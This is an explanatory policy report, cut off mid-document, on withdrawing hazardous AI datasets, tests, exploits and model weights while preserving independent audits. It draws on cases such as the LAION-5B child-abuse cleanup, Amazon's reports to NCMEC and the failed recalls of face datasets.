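# Removing Hazardous AI Artifacts While Keeping Independent Audits Possible

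## What gets withdrawn, and what an auditor needs in order to check it

A hazardous AI artifact is a dataset, capability test, exploit or set of model weights whose possession or use can cause serious harm. Its owner, or the site that hosts it, may withdraw it, which here means ending or narrowing access in any way, from deleting the file to asking users to identify themselves. Withdrawal protects people, but it can also leave outsiders unable to check what the artifact contained, whether it is gone and what it did while it was available.

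NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers have used to build nudity detectors. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported, in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected to be abusive material depicting minors. After the charity sent a notice, the file-sharing site that had offered the collection since 2019 stopped serving those images. By then more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset, or had used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 that the charity examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Removing the images did not change those classifiers. Outsiders can now hardly establish what the classifiers learned from the abusive material, because the obvious comparison requires files that almost nobody may lawfully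 hold.

### Four kinds of artifact

Datasets do harm through their contents. Every copy of a picture of abuse injures the person in it again, and a scraped medical letter exposes the patient. An owner can remove the harmful items and reissue the rest, as happened with the image collection LAION-5B, but Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that models trained on the earlier version "cannot forget the now removed images". Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) note in *AI model disgorgement* that retraining large models from scratch without the questionable material is impractical because it takes so much data and computing power.

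Capability tests measure what a model can do. The hazardous ones are mostly dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The questions, and especially the answer key, may contain the knowledge being tested. An owner can remove the most hazardous items, but the result is a different test with different scores.

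An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software. It is the only one of the four artifacts with a proper fix. Once the software's maker issues a patch, the exploit fails on every machine that has installed the patch, so the exploit may need to be kept secret only for a limited time.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and train it to stop refusing requests. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can correct it or switch it off. If the company releases open weights, which anyone can download and run, it cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded.

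### Forms of withdrawal

| Form | What the owner or host does | What a checker still has |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Destroys the copies it controls | Descriptions, any published fingerprints, stray copies |
| Delisting | Takes down the page or link; the file may survive | The owner's copy, if the owner cooperates |
| Redaction | Cuts or blurs parts and releases the rest | The remainder, and perhaps an older version to compare |
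| Gating | Admits only approved users | Everything, for those who get in |
| Delay | Holds the artifact back until a date or event | Nothing at first, everything later |

Owners mix these forms and often do not say which they have chosen. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) traces six withdrawals. The team behind ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, redacted it by removing more than 600,000 images in 2019 and later blurring the faces of people who appeared incidentally. The creators of Tiny Images took the whole set offline in 2020, published a letter explaining why, and asked everyone to delete their copies. Microsoft deleted the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M from its website in 2019 but did not mention the deletion on the accompanying page. Hosts of model weights can also remove material piecemeal. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting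 a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) describes a platform that had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while plenty of others stayed up.

Luccioni and colleagues want owners to plan for what happens after they withdraw a dataset. They propose sequestering a copy and writing down the principles for granting access to it, because the dataset is still valuable as a research object, legal evidence and a historical record. Many datasets would then be gated instead of deleted.

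An owner who will not keep or share a copy of an artifact can still publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used a file of data on retracted papers and did not redistribute it, but published its hash in a time-stamped record. Anyone who obtains the file elsewhere can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. This is called a hash commitment, and it lets an auditor confirm that a text revealed later is the one that existed when the hash was published. Publishing a hash takes almost no effort and reveals none of the contents, so an auditor cannot tell from the hash whether the contents were harmful.

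### Four audit questions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. An independent auditor is a person or body outside the artifact's owner who checks claims about it and can report findings that the owner dislikes. For a withdrawn artifact there are four things to ask:

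- Was the hazard real?
- Was the removal complete?
- What did the artifact leave in systems built on it?
- Are the owner's reported results right?

Each needs its own evidence. Suppose a university lab publishes PaperTrail, a dataset of 400,000 scanned documents gathered from the web to teach models to read forms. A journalist finds passports and medical letters in it, and the lab deletes the dataset. A company that trained its document reader on PaperTrail then announces that the product repeated no personal details in the company's own tests.

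To judge whether the hazard was real, the auditor needs the documents, or a random sample drawn by the auditor and not the lab. If 3,000 randomly chosen documents include no passport, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that passports make up less than about one in a thousand, which still allows for 400 of them. Matching files against a list of known items misses anything that isn't on the list. For example, the Canadian Centre's review of NudeNet did not search for abuse images that the charity had not already catalogued. Examining the files can also be risky for the person who does it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how an app developer uploaded a dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. His report led to the dataset's removal, and Google locked him out of his accounts for months.

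Without the documents, an auditor can still start checking whether the removal was complete by searching for remaining copies, using hashes of the deleted files, a record of who downloaded them and a list of derived datasets. An ordinary hash changes when someone crops or re-saves an image, so the search will find exact copies but miss altered ones. It also can't find copies on private disks.

The evidence on what PaperTrail left behind is in the company's model and its training records. The model's behaviour alone rarely settles the matter, as *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains. The usual method, membership inference, looks for signs that a particular text is unusually easy for a model to predict. To treat the result as proof, the auditor must know the false positive rate, meaning how often the method would flag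 a model that had never seen the text. Measuring this rate directly would require retraining the model without the text, but outsiders don't know the full training set and can't afford the training.

Substitute comparison documents can mislead an auditor. Documents written after the model's training ended are new to it, but they also mention new people and events, so they make a poor comparison. In a small example of another problem from Zhang and colleagues, a model that never saw document *x* is equally likely to have an error of 0 or 1 on it, while its error on every comparison document is always 1. A rule that treats low error as evidence of training makes no mistakes on the comparison documents but wrongly flags *x* half the time.

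They do find three sound methods. The first uses a canary, a random marker that the owner plants before release. If the lab had stamped a random nine-digit number on a PaperTrail document, the auditor could rank all the possible numbers by how easily the model predicts each. If the model never saw the document, the true number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so with *N* possible numbers its chance of landing in the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*. With a billion possible numbers, its chance of landing in the top thousand is at most one in a million. The second uses a watermark, a hidden signal added to the data before release, which supports a similar test. The third is extraction, in which the model reproduces a long stretch of the document itself.

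Canaries, watermarks and extraction tests are of limited help in checking whether a model was trained on a withdrawn dataset. Canaries and watermarks must be added before publication, and a lab that did not foresee a withdrawal probably won't have added any. Extraction tests require the original data for comparison, and failing to extract any of it does not show that the model wasn't trained on it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall, et al., 2025) lists the verification of training data among the field's unsolved problems.

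To check the company's announcement, the auditor needs the test questions, prompts, scoring rules and logs, and the exact version of the model that the company tested. The auditor needs the lab's deleted files only if the company tested for details taken from them.

### Replication and review

An auditor can check a reported result by replication or by review. Replication means running the test again or running a new test of the same claim. Review means reading someone else's methods and evidence and judging whether they support the conclusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes both. For GPT-5, outside groups applied their own methods to several areas of risk. For the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerous. It asked outsiders to criticise these experiments instead of repeating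 them, because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the equipment and expertise to do so.

OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to the review, but a reviewer relies on the records that the owner provides. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that nothing material is missing, and this problem is worse for a reviewer than for someone who can run the model. According to contract excerpts it published, OpenAI also required assessors to get its written approval before publishing, which is hard to reconcile with an auditor's freedom to report unwelcome findings.

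### Kinds of access

An access regime is the set of rules on who may see or use an artifact, for what purpose, under what safeguards, and what they may publish. For models, the rules usually distinguish three kinds of access. Black-box access is limited to sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. White-box access allows inspecting or modifying its weights and internal activity. Documentary access covers the records around the model, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls documentary access "outside-the-box" and places various grey-box arrangements between black-box and white-box access, such as seeing the probabilities behind a model's choice of words.

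Papers disagree on whether white-box access includes training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as part of white-box access, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access typically excludes it. Casper and colleagues' division suits withdrawn artifacts better, because an auditor can have all of a model's weights and still not know whether a deleted dataset was used to train it. In the PaperTrail case, black-box access would let the auditor attempt extraction and white-box access would let them search the model's internal activity, but they would find the direct answer in the training records.

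*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also observes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. If the system is dangerous, a thorough audit creates one more place from which it could leak.

### Three reasons for secrecy

The reason owners most naturally give for withholding a hazardous artifact is that an outsider could use it to do harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies already withhold details of how their models might contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The risk of misuse is a reason to choose carefully who gets access, but a weak reason to refuse a vetted auditor with good security.

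Owners also keep tests secret so that the questions do not leak into training data, where a model can memorise the answers. Such leaks are common. Luccioni and colleagues cite a study of C4, a large body of web text used to train language models, in which up to 14.4 per cent of the test examples for various language tasks appeared word for word. This reason for secrecy applies equally to tests of school arithmetic and tests about pathogens. It ends when the owner retires the test, and until then a person can read the questions without leaking them into training data by keeping them offline.

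Owners also have a commercial interest in protecting trade secrets and their reputation, and in avoiding lawsuits. A confidentiality agreement can protect trade secrets, but it does not help when the owner is protecting its reputation, because the auditor's finding is itself the threat.

One refusal can serve all of these purposes, and official documents tend to group them together. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, lists trade secrets and controls against misuse in the same sentence as things that outside access can jeopardise. The evidence needed to tell the owner's motives apart is usually in the withheld material.

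The reasons owners give for withdrawing a dataset are a poor guide to the problems with it. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found no standard process for withdrawing datasets, and creators often give no explanation. When they do, it may not match the complaint. Investigators objected that the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M held pictures of private individuals, gathered without consent, but Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over". The website of MegaFace, another face dataset, cited completed goals and the burden of maintenance, apparently soon after a *New York Times* investigation had suggested a breach of Illinois privacy law. In 2026 the data-sharing site Kaggle removed a stroke dataset for copyright infringement (Retraction Watch, *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*), although critics had been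 questioning whether the data were reliable. These mismatches don't prove bad faith, because, as Luccioni and colleagues accept, an owner who fears legal liability may be unable to give its reasons in full.

It is also hard to tell why a developer discloses less about its training data. Stability AI disclosed that early versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION's data, but the documentation for a 2024 version mentions only a wide variety of synthetic and filtered public data. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, suggest that growing scrutiny may explain the change, but outsiders have little information beyond that suggestion.

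### Five positions

People who have had to choose between removing a hazard and keeping it open to inspection have taken five positions:

- Delete the artifact, because some material does harm for as long as copies exist and no audit justifies keeping it.
- Leave it public, because outsiders can examine only what they can reach, a view that *Multimodal datasets* (2021) took in arguing that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards.
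- Keep it secret until a deadline, so that whoever can repair the flaw has time to do so before everyone learns of it.
- Admit vetted users, with checks on identity and purpose that grow stricter as the risk rises.
- Appoint inspectors who see what the public cannot and report on it, an approach for which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees particular use where testing is highly specialised or classified.

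## The case for deletion: child sexual abuse material in training data

Deletion is easiest to defend for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most hazardous artifacts are dangerous because of how someone might use them later, but a picture of abuse does harm for as long as it circulates, and no patch or deadline ends that harm. Kerry Smith runs the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to stop the spread of such images online. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), she said that AI tools let survivors be "victimised all over again with just a few clicks". Offenders train image generators on existing pictures of a particular child to produce new ones, so a copy left in a dataset can also be used for further abuse.

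The law is correspondingly strict. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, set out who may do what, mainly from a US perspective:

| | Public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View or hold the material | No | Only in narrow cases | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
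| Train a model on it | No | Only in narrow cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

Academic researchers have no separate column because, for this purpose, they are members of the public. A university that kept a sequestered copy of a dataset containing child sexual abuse material would be committing a crime, even though Luccioni and colleagues advise keeping such copies of withdrawn datasets in general.

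Hotlines such as the IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) can lawfully hold the images. They hash the images and share the hashes with companies, which can then find and delete copies without viewing them. The Canadian Centre's web-crawling system, Project Arachnid, has sent nearly 50 million removal notices since 2017, according to the centre's *Disrupting the worldwide spread of child sexual abuse material*. Leaving the work to specialists also spares others from viewing the material, which can cause lasting trauma.

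The case for deletion is strong because the public loses little when an owner deletes this material. No member of the public could lawfully have inspected it, and the few bodies that can inspect it keep their own copies and can run checks on everyone's behalf.

### The LAION-5B study

The main precedent is LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each paired with a caption. The German non-profit LAION published it for research. The list doesn't contain the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it has to download them. Developers did this to train several image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

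In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that some of the links led to abuse images. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains how the researchers established this without viewing any of the images. They relied mainly on software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which computes a fingerprint of an image, called a perceptual hash, and compares it with databases of known abuse material. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or re-saves the image. The researchers reported their matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre confirmed them where it could.

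404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the study found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The other 2,218 could still be abuse material. LAION describes the 1,008 as links that still worked in December 2023, so many of the others may have been impossible to check because their links were dead.

Thiel also recommended that people stop distributing, where feasible, models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures. He was more cautious about how the abuse images had affected those models. He wrote that the images did not necessarily have a drastic effect on a model's output, because a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. He thought they probably had some influence all the same, and that repeated copies of one picture were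 a particular problem because they reinforced the image of a specific victim. He therefore recommended withdrawing the model weights as a precaution, without a measurement of the harm that the images had done to the models.

LAION took down the dataset and all the derivatives it knew of on 19 December 2023, and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. When it announced its repaired dataset, LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally tell the owner first, so that the owner can act before wrongdoers learn where to look.

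The complaint has some force. With earlier notice, LAION could have taken the dataset offline before the publicity began. But Stanford had already reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, and removal of the pictures at their source was under way when it published. LAION's leaders had also discussed the possibility of abuse material in their datasets as far back as 2021, in public chats that 404 Media found, and the filters LAION built that year had let these links through.

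### How LAION repaired the dataset

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The cleaning relied on hashes of every linked image, which LAION had computed in early 2023 to guard against someone later replacing an image with a harmful one. When the hotlines sent hashes of known abuse material, LAION could find matches by comparing the two lists, without anyone opening a suspect link.

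| Source of hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Sum of the matches | | 2,861 |
| Links removed after matching | | 2,236 |

The two charities supplied the 16.2 million hashes that LAION advertises. The three match counts in LAION's announcement add up to 2,861, not the 2,236 it gives as the total. The difference is probably due to links that matched two lists, which count twice in the sum but once in the total. Thiel had worked with the Canadian Centre, so many of the pictures on his list were probably on the charity's list too.

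The charities' lists account for at most 1,147 of the removed links (1,129 plus 18). At least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Thiel's short list. LAION caught these links because Thiel had already searched this particular dataset; none of the charities' sixteen million hashes matched them. This is probably because LAION matched cryptographic hashes, which fail if a website has re-saved the picture, while Thiel had also used perceptual ones. The choice of partner mattered just as much. If LAION had worked only with the IWF, it would have found 18 matches and could have truthfully announced that it had removed every match.

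LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to suspected material that its partners knew of, and argues that the figure refutes claims of many thousands. That argument is weak because matching known images can't count unknown ones. The method also had gaps for known images, since at least 1,400 of Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched no entry, which LAION doesn't explain.

It also estimates that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were dead by the time of Thiel's study. Dead links make it less likely that someone downloading the images today will get this material, but earlier models may have been trained on it, since an image can be hashed only if somebody once downloaded it.

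LAION then had to publish the cleaned dataset without exposing the suspect links. If it had removed only those 2,236 links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of suspected abuse images. So LAION removed about 65 million entries, using an automatic score for sexual content together with keywords that child-protection organisations had recommended. About one in 29,000 of the removed entries is a suspect link. Someone who still holds the original can make the same comparison and delete all the removed entries without learning which were illegal. The wider removal may also have included abuse images that nobody had identified.

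### Auditing the repair

There is good evidence that the hazard was real, but outsiders have to take it on trust. The Canadian Centre, which can lawfully view suspected images, confirmed Thiel's matches where it could. LAION points out that no third party has since checked the figure of 1,008.

Human Rights Watch separately sent LAION 399 links to legal images that might expose private information about children. LAION inspected the images, concluded that only some of them did, and removed all 399 anyway. It couldn't have inspected the hotlines' matches to dispute them, because those images were illegal.

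Re-LAION-5B contains no link whose hash matched the partners' lists as of July 2024. It may still link to abuse images that no hotline had catalogued or to altered copies that the hashes missed, and the cleanup did not remove anything from copies of the original dataset on other people's disks.

The repair does not change what models already trained on the images learned from them. Even with a clean model to compare with Stable Diffusion, an auditor would need to examine what each could produce, and for most auditors testing this directly would be a crime.

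Auditors can check only part of LAION's reported results. Removing 65 million entries hides the illegal links from anyone comparing the two versions, including an auditor, who can't tell whether 200 or 20,000 of the deleted entries were suspect. The Canadian Centre or the IWF could repeat the matching if they had LAION's hashes.

Outsiders can still check LAION's arithmetic, and one figure looks odd. LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5,526,641,167 pairs, but subtracting 65 million from 5.8 billion leaves more than 5.7 billion. Even the stricter of the two released versions, from which LAION removed 176 million entries to exclude most adult content, should have about 5.6 billion. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as entries lost in processing, but LAION's announcement doesn't give one.

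### What hash lists miss

British regulators have started to treat matching against lists of known abuse material as inadequate. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom finalised rules in November 2026 requiring large platforms to detect abuse material that nobody has fingerprinted, though only in content that users share publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Detecting new material requires classifiers that estimate from an image's appearance whether it shows abuse, and someone who is allowed to view the images needs to check the results.

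NudeNet, the collection of nudity-detection images from the previous section, shows what such a person adds. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked it using both image matching and manual review. Of the nearly 680 images it flagged, more than 120 showed identified or known victims. Others showed children whose ages the reviewers had to judge from the pictures, which can't be done with a list of hashes. The charity also advised research ethics boards to ask where a project's data come from before approving the project.

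The lists are hard for an outsider to check. Owners everywhere may delete a lawful picture that a hotline lists by mistake, or keep an illegal one that it leaves out. Finding either error requires the original images, and members of the public can't obtain even the hashes. Specialist checking therefore depends on trust in a handful of organisations. They could reduce the need for that trust by reviewing random samples of one another's lists, because each may lawfully view the material.

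### Amazon's million reports

Before training its AI models, Amazon compared the data it had gathered with a database of known abuse images and deleted the matches, but its reports to NCMEC included almost nothing about the material. NCMEC received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and most came from Amazon, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by The Star.

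NCMEC called the reports "inactionable", even though the deletion policy appears to have worked as intended. The reports contained almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online, so the police could not look for the offenders and NCMEC could not get the pictures removed at their source. Other companies sent far fewer AI-related reports but included details that investigators could use.

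The contrast with LAION-5B complicates the case for deletion. LAION's dataset was public and consisted of links, so Thiel could give the addresses to people who could act on them. Amazon's deletions from its private data may have left the same pictures on the websites they came from.

Amazon and NCMEC disagree about whether the company could have given more detail in its reports. Amazon says that it obtained the data from outside sources and lacks the details that would make a report useful. It told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). NCMEC wrote in an email to the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn that "they choose not to give detail".

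Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* adds that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash. Amazon almost certainly had the hash, because it needed one to make the match. NCMEC's reporting system has no dedicated field for some kinds of hash, which may partly explain the omission, but it does have a free-text box.

No one outside Amazon can say how many of the reports concerned real abuse material. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC said it learned this only about a week before the article appeared. Without the files or hashes, it could not check for itself. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so NCMEC is poorly placed to check the company independently, although it did criticise Amazon publicly.

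The missing details also misled people about how AI was involved. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Newspapers and politicians took the total as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. Amazon says none of its reports involved AI-generated images. If so, at least 78 per cent of the total did not.

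The mistake has been hard to correct. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* repeated it when covering the PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill on training data. In July 2026, six months after Bloomberg's article, Kale and colleagues still cited more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material for the same half-year.

### When the test is a crime

Even perfectly cleaned training data would not show that a model is safe. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless stand-ins, training image generators on pictures of blonde people and, separately, pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blonde people in glasses, although the training data contained no such pictures. They also cite an experiment in which other researchers removed 94 per cent of the pictures of children from a model's training data, and the model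 could still produce children wearing glasses. By the same mechanism, a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and legal adult pornography might be able to combine them.

Someone therefore has to test the finished model, and the obvious way is to ask it for an abuse image. In the United States, intentionally generating one is illegal, whatever the reason. Developers report that they either test substitute concepts or avoid the subject. Hotlines are allowed to hold abuse images but not to generate them to test a model. The police are allowed to do both, but Kale and colleagues warn that they might lack the money or technical expertise. An independent auditor is in a worse position than any of these groups because they have neither the legal permission of the police nor the developer's access to the model.

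Britain has gone furthest towards a remedy. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law left companies "legally blocked" from testing their models for this output, or at significant legal risk if they tried. Parliament responded with sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026.

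These sections protect testers only once the Secretary of State makes regulations. The regulations can give a defence to people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology. The tests must aim to find out whether something has been made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. The defence can cover making and possessing indecent images of children, as well as offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The regulations may also set conditions and fees for authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and make breaches punishable by a fine.

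Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and the government does not appear to have made any yet. Until it does, testers in Britain have no more protection than before. The government's AI Security Institute expects a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities, to be authorised, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The institute and the Home Office still have to design the safeguards with outside experts, including measures to stop images leaking and to protect testers.

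The scheme has some gaps as a basis for independent audits. Sections 111 and 112 do not require testers to be independent of the company whose model they test, or to publish anything, though the regulations could add such conditions. A developer with permission to test its own model would learn something useful, but the public would still have to trust the developer's account. Parliament won't vote on individual authorisations. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes choosing testers as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The definition of testing concerns what a technology can create and is hard to read as covering a search through a training dataset, so someone in the position of Thiel's team would probably gain nothing from the scheme.

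American law offers auditors less. In October 2026 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects private possession at home of AI-generated abuse images that show no real person. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) calls the ruling narrow by design, and the judge who wrote it invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it. The ruling would be a poor legal basis for an audit because companies and universities don't test models in private homes, and testers can't be sure in advance that a model won't depict a real child from its training data.

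Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its law on possessing abuse material, but testers there still face stricter federal law. Pfefferkorn therefore argued in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* for a narrow federal safe harbour, which would give immunity from prosecution for testing within set limits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) had already asked governments for clear guidelines on testing models for illegal content and, where appropriate, similar protection.

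These proposals differ in whom they would protect. Pfefferkorn's would let technology companies test their own models without fear of prosecution. Kale and colleagues would let "vetted institutions" run limited tests under secure conditions, and these institutions could include bodies with no stake in the result. An independent auditor would need both the second kind of permission and access to the model.

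## The case for leaving artifacts public: open scrutiny and failed recalls

Most withdrawn artifacts, including face photographs, language models and attack code, are legal to hold, and many researchers think owners and hosts were wrong to take them down. Their first argument is that outsiders can find hazards in public artifacts without the owner's permission. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traces the withdrawal of four image datasets of people to one investigation by two outsiders, Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. Two other outsiders, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, found slurs among the labels of Tiny Images. The Stanford team could find abuse images through LAION-5B because LAION had published the dataset's links.

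Closed collections escape this kind of scrutiny. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane criticised ImageNet but credited it with being open to examination, unlike "secretive and opaque datasets". A year later, *Multimodal datasets* examined an earlier LAION collection and noted that large institutions had until then kept datasets of that size internal. It warned that these hidden datasets were likely to have devastating effects on marginalised communities.

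The critics also doubt that a recall, meaning the withdrawal of an artifact that others already have, reaches the users most likely to cause harm. Careful researchers notice the recall and delete their copies, while careless or malicious users keep theirs. A recall may therefore hinder auditors more than it hinders abusers.

However, public access doesn't guarantee that anybody looks. ImageNet's offensive labels would have offended people when it was released in 2009, but critical work on them first appeared nearly a decade later. Peng and colleagues suggest this was partly because critical studies of datasets used to be harder to publish. Open scrutiny can also do harm. Prabhu and Birhane worried that publicity would help others identify people in the pictures, so they stopped that line of analysis and emailed a single example to the dataset's curator.

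### Two withdrawn face datasets

Peng and colleagues tested whether recalls work by following two datasets that their owners withdrew in 2019, DukeMTMC and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), DukeMTMC came from eight surveillance cameras that filmed people on the Duke University campus in 2014 without their consent.

The researchers listed all the derivatives they could find, including cropped, cleaned and relabelled versions and models trained on the images. They then collected the papers that cited an original or a derivative. One researcher read about a fifth of these papers and recorded which had used the data.

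| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Original still available | Yes | None found |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |

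Extrapolating from the sample to all the citing papers suggests roughly 275 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC in 2020 alone. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers kept finding derivatives missing from their list. DukeMTMC was used more even though the original was no longer available, because its derivatives were enough for most purposes. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) reports an earlier count of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, 116 of them through derived datasets.

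A withdrawal can work by making data hard to get or by persuading people to stop using it, and Microsoft and the Duke researchers managed neither. Microsoft's remark that a research challenge had finished gave users no reason to stop, and the Duke apology appeared in a student newspaper, not on the dataset's page. Both licences disappeared from official websites along with the data. The MS-Celeb-1M licence had prohibited redistributing the dataset or its derivatives, so when Microsoft took down the page, it also removed the notice against sharing copies. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories containing models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and only three had kept its restriction to non-commercial research.

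The study shows that people kept using the data, but not how much more they would have used it without the withdrawals. Some of the 2020 papers must also report experiments finished before the data came down.

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) looked for projects on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. It found four and compared this with the 21 in the earlier study, but the drop may be partly due to its search method. GitHub's own search had turned up no machine learning systems, so the paper used a general web search for the dataset's name instead.

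The surviving copies have also been useful to auditors. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) examines how having your photograph in a system's training data affects its ability to identify you. This is a version of the third audit question, what the artifact left in systems built on it, and answering it takes both a realistic model and the data behind it. Microsoft had already withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, so the study used a derived version that another research group still offered. A completely successful recall would have prevented the study. However, a sequestered copy with rules for access would have served just as well, so the case is a stronger argument for preserving the data than for leaving it public.

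### Making a recall reach its users

The framework that Luccioni and colleagues propose is meant to repair many of these faults. In the six withdrawals they studied, only the creators of Tiny Images told users what to do with their copies. They want every owner to file a report that covers six things:

- the reasons for the withdrawal and the risks it addresses
- a plan for ending access, warning users and dealing with derivatives
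- a way to appeal
- a timeline that gives users time to respond
- rules for later access to a sequestered copy
- a check by conferences that new papers do not use the dataset

Each dataset would also have a permanent identifier, and a central repository would record its status. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* adds that hosts should number every version and keep a page with the report and the original description after the data is removed. An auditor could then at least tell which version a model's developer had used.

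Luccioni and colleagues illustrate the report with FaceFeels, an invented dataset of six million faces. The lab emails everyone who applied to download it, asks another host to remove its copy within 30 days, and supplies a notice to post in its place. The lab can email applicants because it required them to use a university address and kept the addresses. An owner who allowed anonymous downloads could not contact the people who had the data.

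Scientific publishing has had formal retractions for much longer, and its record suggests that a central register isn't enough. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* searched a large collection of research papers used to train language models for 38,422 retracted papers and found about a third of them. For 79 per cent of those, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The study also took a random sample of 400 retracted papers and found 397 in OpenAlex, a public index of research. OpenAlex marked 392 as retracted, yet other work had cited 212 of the 397 a year or more after the retraction. Some of these citations may have criticised the retracted papers, and the study could not measure how often they did. Still, the information was nearly complete and freely available, and many people evidently didn't consult it. Conference checks therefore look like the most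 useful part of the framework, because they require somebody to look up the dataset before a paper appears.

### Withdrawn weights

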